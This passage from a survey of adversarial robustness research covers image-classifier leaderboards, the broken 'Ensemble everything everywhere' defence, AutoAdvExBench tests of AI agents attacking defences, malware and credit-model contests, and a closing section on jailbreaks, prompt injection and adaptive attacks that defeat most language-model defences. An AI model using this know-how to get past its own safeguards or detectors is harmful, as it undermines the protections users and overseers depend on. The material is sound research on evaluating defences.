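| WideResNet-50-2 | 2024 | 68.9 | 69.6% | 48.4% | 42.4% |
| XCiT-S12 | 2022 | 26.3 | 74.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| XCiT-L12 | 2022 | 103.8 | 75.8% | 52.1% | 49.6% |
| ViT-S with convolutional stem | 2023 | 22.8 | 73.4% | 51.8% | 49.5% |
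| ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stem | 2023 | 28.6 | 73.4% | 55.1% | 50.1% |
| ConvNeXt-S with convolutional stem | 2023 | 50.3 | 75.0% | 56.1% | 53.6% |
| Swin-B | 2022 | 87.8 | 75.3% | 42.3% | 38.8% |
| Swin-B | 2024 | 87.8 | 79.1% | 55.6% | 53.1% |

XCiT, ViT and Swin are transformers, and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with some design choices taken from transformers. A convolutional stem is a short stack of convolutional layers at the input that replaces the single step of cutting the image into patches.

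The newer designs can be much more robust with fewer weights. The ViT-S was 9.5 points more accurate under AutoAttack than the 2020 WideResNet, with a third as many weights. Size also helped within the XCiT family, where a network four times as large gained 6.5 points.

But the two Swin-B networks have the same architecture and differ by 14.3 points, so the difference must come from their training. The older one did worse than the 2020 WideResNet. A modern architecture therefore gives no robustness by itself, and part of the advantage of the ViT and ConvNeXt networks may also come from better training. With 1,000 images, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is small compared with these gaps.

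AutoAttack lowered every network's accuracy 2.3 to 6.0 points further than 100 steps of PGD did. The 2024 WideResNet was more accurate than XCiT-S12 under PGD but slightly less accurate under AutoAttack.

### The remaining cost in ordinary accuracy

Bunzel argues that papers on robust networks obscure how much accuracy is lost by seldom reporting the accuracy of ordinary networks. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet. The leading robust classifiers score 5.9 and 12.2 points lower, respectively, on unmodified images.

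These comparisons reflect both the accuracy lost to adversarial training and differences in design. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture, the average gap was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Many of the CIFAR-10 comparisons are approximate because nobody had published results for ordinary versions of the largest WideResNets. For some of these, Bunzel substituted a smaller WideResNet with 95.34% accuracy.

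The CIFAR-10 leader loses less than two points of accuracy compared with that stand-in. The network of Mądry and colleagues had been about eight points less accurate than an ordinary one and had correctly classified fewer than half of its test images under attack. Later methods raised robust accuracy by about 30 points while also reducing the loss of accuracy on unmodified images. On ImageNet, the average accuracy of robust models on unmodified images also rose, from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024.

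A defender can also mix the outputs of a robust classifier and an ordinary one. MixedNUTS, which does this, comes closest to the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 4.27 points below it.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that seemed to make this expensive training unnecessary. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) reported results close to the best on the leaderboard, 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, without adversarial training. The defence feeds the network noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions, computes logits from many of its layers and combines them with a rule called CrossMax:

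1. For each layer, subtract that layer's highest logit from all its logits, so that its favourite class scores 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. For each class, sort the layers' scores and return the k-th highest. The released code uses k = 3.

Suppose that three layers give two classes the logits (5, 1), (4, 2) and (0, 9). Their average is (3, 4), so the second class wins because of the third layer's extreme logits. The first step of CrossMax changes the logits to (0, −4), (0, −2) and (−9, 0), and the second step leaves them unchanged. With k = 2, the result is (0, −2), and the first class wins. An attacker who changes only one layer's answer therefore gains little.

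Fort and Lakshminarayanan also started from a plain grey image and followed the network's gradient towards a class. The result looked like that class to a person, whereas attacks on an ordinary network usually produce what looks like noise. Robust networks often have such interpretable gradients, so the pictures suggested that this network was robust and that its gradients were usable.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first tested whether the original attack was strong enough by building a known weakness into the model. They retrained the last layer so that every picture had an adversarial example nearby, then ran the attack. A sound attack should find nearly all of these examples, but this one found only 60%.

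They then trained the defence with the released code and attacked it in stages. Each figure is the average of ten runs on 100 test images, with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over the defence's randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
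| The same, with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The attackers' most useful change was to remove CrossMax while computing the perturbation. CrossMax's output depends on only a few of the layers' scores, and a small change in the picture can alter which ones. The attackers made a copy of the defence with a simple average in place of CrossMax, ran PGD on the copy and tested the resulting images on the real defence. Athalye and colleagues had used a similar method in 2018 for steps without a usable gradient.

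The remaining accuracy of about 11% and 14% is far below what adversarial training achieves. The gradients were indeed interpretable, but that was a poor indicator of robustness. AutoAttack was also the wrong test for a defence with so much randomness, and RobustBench's rules exclude such defences.

### An error in the attack, and the defender's reply

These are corrected figures. The first version of the evaluation, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, reported much lower figures of 4% and 1%. Fort tried to reproduce the attack in late 2024 and found that it exceeded the perturbation budget.

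Fort (2025) explains the mistake in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran for 20 rounds, and each round kept its changes within 8/255 of its starting image. Every round after the first started from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach about 16/255 after two rounds and 160/255 after all 20. The attackers acknowledged the error. Their new version saves the finished images with one program and tests them against the defence with another, which makes such a mistake easier to catch.

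Fort maintained that the defence was meaningfully robust. In a preliminary test with the correct budget, a stronger version that used all 54 layers of the network kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues measured 13.6%, but they attacked the smaller version that the public code produces, so the two results do not conflict. Both are far below the original 48%.

Fort also argued that some successful attacks should not count as failures of the defence. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked pictures and a short list of classes to choose from. Most people saw a road in the picture labelled "house" and a mountain in the one labelled "sea", as the model had. Bartoldson and colleagues had found many such cases, so the objection is reasonable, but two chosen pictures cannot show how much of the lost accuracy it explains. Zhang and colleagues also found some changes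 they could interpret, including a cat that had become more like a dog, and others they could not.

### AI agents as attackers

Evaluations like this one still depend on a few specialists. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated. In 2025, Carlini, Rando and colleagues introduced *AutoAdvExBench* to measure how much of this work AI agents could do.

They first searched some 612,000 papers for image defences with public code and narrowed these to 211 suitable ones. Most of the code no longer ran, even after hours of work. The final set has 51 implementations from 46 papers, and 24 more from a self-study course that rewrote known defences as clean, readable exercises. The set includes few variants of adversarial training, because an attack on one would usually work on the others.

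An agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half its original value. General coding agents broke none of the defences, so Carlini and colleagues divided the work into four stages. The agent first writes a program that runs the defence on an image, then makes that program differentiable, then tries a single FGSM step, and finally extends that step to an iterative attack such as PGD. The table shows the number of the 51 real defences for which each model completed each stage.

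| Stage | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the defence | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Usable gradients | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| FGSM | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Iterative attack | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Most failures came early. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not get 20 of the defences to run in the required form, and no model broke any of the 16 written for the first version of the TensorFlow software library, because the models kept calling functions that this version did not have. A defence that survived the agents was therefore not necessarily hard to attack. When an agent obtained misleading gradients, it never found a way around the masking, which is where a human specialist would spend most of their effort.

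The exercises were much easier than the real defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke only 13, although it did almost twice as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the real defences. Giving a model the published paper describing a successful attack on a defence did not help much, so the models were probably not just repeating attacks from their training data.

Later in 2025, the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reported better results. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences, and a group of agents together broke 87% and 37%. The attacks were also cheap, having cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in the first set of tests.

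These successes apply only to the particular implementations tested, some of which may have had simplified code or poor settings. As of March 2026, the project's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, listed no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. AI agents have become much better at programming since these tests, so they could probably now exceed 37%.

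## Competitions on malware, bank transactions and language models

Researchers have also run contests for malware detectors, credit models and language models. As in the image contests, attackers did far more damage when they had the model or could adapt to the defence, but they relied less on gradients.

### Changing a program without breaking it

A static malware detector judges a file without running it. To evade one, an attacker must alter a malicious program so that the detector accepts it and the program still works. The need to keep the program working is stricter than an image attack's pixel budget in some ways and much looser in others. Any pixel values within the budget make a valid picture, but changing a single byte can stop a program from running, and a gradient may point towards a combination of features that no working program has. However, the attacker can often add a lot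 of material that the program never uses, and the file doesn't have to look unchanged to a person.

It also makes successful attacks harder to verify. An attack on an image classifier has worked if the altered image is within the budget and gets a wrong label, but when a detector accepts an altered malware file, someone still has to show that the file does what it did before. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier studies of Android malware had often checked only that altered apps could be installed and started, and had therefore overestimated their attacks' success. Its own attacks passed a stricter test and still achieved high evasion rates in white-box and black-box settings.

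### The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition

The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) began in 2019 as a white-box contest. Attackers had the code and parameters of three open-source detectors and tried to get 50 malicious files past them, according to Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*. SECRET (2021), a research team at the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil, reports that it evaded all three and tied for first place.

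In 2020, the organisers added a defence track and hid two of the three models from the attackers. Only two teams submitted valid defences, according to *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) by CUJO AI, the security company behind the contest. The winner was PEberus, from the Technical University of Braunschweig. According to *Against All Odds* (2020), it combined several classifiers with a stateful defence, which uses information from earlier files. SECRET still got all 50 files past all three models.

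The 2021 results looked much better for the defenders when measured by individual files. Attackers sent almost 90,000 altered files to six models, and the best models missed less than 0.2% of them, according to CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021). But the leading attackers still got between 25 and 32 of the 50 malware samples past every model, and no model caught every version of more than 18 of the 50 samples (36%).

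The 0.2% figure is so low because it includes every failed attempt. SECRET lists 86,860 queries from ten attackers, and one team that finished third made 55,701 of them. The winning attackers needed only 600. CUJO AI's figures for the winners also seem to count a file sent to six models as six queries. If the overall total does the same, each model received about 14,500 files, and the best model missed 1.1%.

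That model was SECRET's own, with 162 evasions, while the other five had between 193 and 1,840. SECRET's model was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer. The team trained it on about a million labelled files and 50 adversarial files from the 2020 contest, and left out features based on text strings because attackers can easily change them. The team then set the model to flag as many files as the rules allowed.

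The rules limited false alarms to 1% on a set of files chosen by the organisers. SECRET's model passed this check, but when the team tried it on harmless software from other sources, it flagged almost everything. A detector that flags every file is useless but impossible to evade, so the low evasion count is weak evidence of robustness. SECRET remarked that the contest had rewarded overfitting. However, some of the 162 evasions happened only because the model had run out of memory and frozen.

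Mosquera's runner-up defence, described in *amsqr at MLSEC-2021*, tried to slow attackers down, on the assumption that they could eventually get past any machine learning defence. It passed each file through several layers, including a check for similarity to malware it had already caught, rules for unusual file structures, and a randomised group of neural networks. The Adversarial Vision Challenge had banned defences from using memory or randomness. An attacker with a copy of such a defence could clear its memory between attempts and measure its average response, so these layers would probably help much less in a white-box contest.

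In 2021, attackers had no gradients for the other teams' models, but some had a model of their own. SECRET assumed that files that evaded its own detector would usually evade the others too, and they mostly did. Mosquera also ran white-box attacks on his own defence. SECRET and Mosquera took the top two places in both tracks, and CUJO AI attributes their slight edge as attackers to knowledge of their own defences. SECRET's winning defence therefore faced a partial white-box test, in which its own builders got more than half of the samples past it.

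An attacker who has the weights of a random forest still can't get useful gradients from it. Each tree classifies a file through a series of yes-or-no tests, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, as it is with JPEG compression. A failed gradient attack is therefore not evidence that the forest is robust.

### The 2025 Android malware contest

Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues organised the Robust Android Malware Detection Competition for the 2025 SaTML conference on secure machine learning. One track used a budget similar to a pixel budget. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025), in *DeepTrust*, describe the rules and their winning entry. The track represented each app as a list of 1,461,078 yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a particular permission. If x is the original list and x′ the altered one, the limit was

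‖x′ − x‖₁ ≤ k, with k = 25, 50 or 100

so the attacker could change at most k answers. The simulated attacker knew the features and could see a detector's score for any number of queries, but had no gradients. Detectors could raise false alarms on at most 1% of harmless apps, and the organisers ranked them by the share of 1,250 malicious apps they still caught after 100 changes.

| Detector | False alarms | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
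|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 1.0% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |
| SecSVM | 0.4% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| C-PCT | 0.4% | 59.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| DREBIN | 0.4% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| DeepTrust's main network alone | 1.7% | 80.2% | 47.0% | 26.6% | 12.4% |

DREBIN is a well-known linear detector from 2014. SecSVM is a version of it that spreads its weights more evenly, so changing a few features has less effect. C-PCT is a neural network designed for data that change over time. DeepTrust won clearly, but missed four-fifths of the malware after 100 changes.

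DeepTrust uses two neural networks with the same architecture. Both had adversarial training, adapted to yes-or-no features from the faster method of Shafahi and colleagues, but the main network had a stronger form of it. The system works as follows:

1. If the main network gives an app a score of at least 0.78, the system returns that score.
2. Otherwise, it returns the second network's score if that is at least 0.5 or if a separate anomaly detector responds.
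3. In all other cases, it returns the main network's score.

The system labels an app as malware if the returned score is at least 0.5. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues argue that attackers find this sequence hard to beat because they can't tell which network produced the score. Suppose the main network gives an app 0.80 and the second gives it 0.95. The attacker sees 0.80. If a change lowers the main network's score to 0.77, the system switches to the second network and returns 0.95. An attacker who follows the returned score would undo the change, even though it was progress against the main network.

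An attacker with the weights would see both scores and could try to lower them together. Part of DeepTrust's advantage may therefore come from misleading the search, much as gradient masking does. The second network may also add some real robustness. At 100 changes, the full system caught 19.9% of the malware, compared with 12.4% for the main network alone, and it raised fewer false alarms. The contest did not run a gradient attack on the system, so 19.9% is only an upper bound on its white-box detection rate.

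In another track, the attacker altered real apps without knowing the model or its features, again changing at most 100 features. DeepTrust, which was not an official entry in this track, caught 77.7% of the altered malware, almost as much as without an attack. This rate is higher than the earlier 19.9% partly because the attacker knew less and partly because the altered apps still had to work.

Other Android detectors have done badly in white-box tests. *Rapid degradation of linear Android Malware detection under white-box feature-space perturbations* (Irawan and Atmajaya, 2026) reports that PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.10 reduced linear detectors' F1 scores, which reflect both missed malware and false alarms, by 68% to 84%. This budget lets the attacker change every feature slightly, and the altered features may not correspond to any real app. The paper also reports that PGD was consistently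 stronger than FGSM, which is odd because one full FGSM step on a single linear model already does the most damage the budget allows.

The Android contest does not appear to have returned in 2026. SaTML's *Competitions* page for that year lists four contests, on subjects such as hidden backdoors and AI agents. None of them is about evading malware detectors.

### Bank transactions

In *Designing an attack-defense game*, Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues (2023) ran a contest with a white-box and a black-box phase on the same kind of task. The model used a customer's last 300 card transactions to estimate the risk that the customer would fail to repay a loan. Attackers could change up to ten transactions per customer, and each amount had to stay within the usual range for that type of merchant.

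The organisers measured the damage by ROC AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen customer who repaid. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

In the first phase, 58 participants had full access to the organisers' neural network. The best attack reduced its ROC AUC from about 0.69 to about 0.25, so the model ranked a defaulter as riskier than a reliable customer only about a quarter of the time. Zaytsev and colleagues estimate that this took about two weeks. In the second phase, the ten best attackers faced the ten best defenders without seeing their models. ROC AUC fell by only about 0.05 on average, and some attacks had almost no effect.

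The winning defence consisted mostly of gradient boosting models, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. These models used averages and totals over a customer's transactions, and three of the five ignored any feature that an attacker could change. The winners also trained a filter to recognise suspicious transactions and remove them before the models made their prediction.

After the contest, the organisers tested several defences against attacks built on different models. The table gives ROC AUC for two of these attacks.

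| Defence | No attack | Gradient attack built on the basic neural network | Search attack built on the single boosting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic neural network | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Single boosting model | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Five boosting models | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Boosting models with filter | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Each attack severely damaged the model it was built on but did almost no harm to the other type of model. Access to the model mattered more in this contest than access to its gradients. The boosting model has no useful gradient, but an attacker with a copy could try many transactions and keep those that changed its score the most. The same kind of search reduced the basic neural network to 0.40, doing almost as much damage as the gradient attack.

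The attacks in this comparison were built without the filter, so its score of 0.72 in the last row is weak evidence of white-box robustness. An attacker who had the filter could choose transactions that it would accept. The organisers also built a model that used only features beyond the attacker's control. It was immune to these changes by design, but giving up the other features reduced its score to 0.69 on the same data.

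Zaytsev and colleagues conclude that concealing the model is the most effective defence. Their results show that secrecy helped against these attackers, but the five boosting models fell to 0.53 under an attack on a related model. Secrecy therefore gives much less protection if the attacker can build a similar model.

### Language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests and to follow their users' instructions. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to produce something it should refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to turn it against the user. Researchers have often tested defences against these attacks with a fixed list of old attacks, or with a general attack program they did not adapt to the defence.

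Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-examined 12 such defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They used gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and human attackers, choosing the approach that seemed most promising for each defence and putting considerable computing power into it. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

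Two defences that use prompts to keep the model focused on the user's task let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but adaptive search succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of prompt injection, rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive search. Of four separate detectors that screen text for attacks, the most resistant, PIGuard, still failed against 71% of attacks. The tests used different benchmarks, so these figures cannot be used to rank the defences.

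The defence MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions again. An adaptive search succeeded against it 76% of the time without any information about this mechanism and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. Knowing how the defence worked therefore helped, but most of the attack's success came from persistent search with feedback.

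Nasr and colleagues compare the failure of defences trained on existing attacks with earlier results for images, where defences such as PubDef, trained on a fixed set of adversarial examples, had also failed against adaptive attacks.

The team also held an online contest with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of tasks and defences, the participants together succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases. Although this compares hundreds of people with one program, it shows that people could find attacks the program had missed.

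### Why gradients work less well on words

A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a word cannot become slightly different. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each as a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker with the weights can compute the gradient of the loss L with respect to an embedding e, and use it to estimate the effect of replacing that token with another whose embedding is e′:

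L(e′) ≈ L(e) + ∇L(e) · (e′ − e)

This estimate is reliable only for small changes, such as PGD's steps on an image. In text, following the gradient usually leads to a point that matches no token, and the nearest token may be far enough away to make the estimate badly wrong. Changing one word can also alter the meaning of the whole sentence.

A passage of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁹⁴ possible versions, too many to try them all. GCG, a widely used attack, uses gradients to narrow the choice and then tests the candidates on the model. According to Nasr and colleagues, optimising 20 tokens with GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total. By comparison, AutoAttack needed about 5,000 predictions per image on one of the largest CIFAR-10 networks.

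It is also harder to measure whether an attack on a language model has succeeded. An image classifier's answer is right or wrong, but someone has to judge whether a language model's reply is harmful. Researchers often use another model as the judge, but it can make mistakes or be fooled, so Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

Gradient attacks on text can still work. One succeeded 96% of the time against RPO, a defence that adds an optimised prompt, almost as often as a reinforcement learning attack. But Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient methods unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly on the text. PGD and stronger attacks usually give similar results on adversarially trained image classifiers, so surviving a thorough gradient attack is fairly good evidence that such a classifier is robust. A language model may survive one only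 because the search failed, and a person might still break it by rewording the request.
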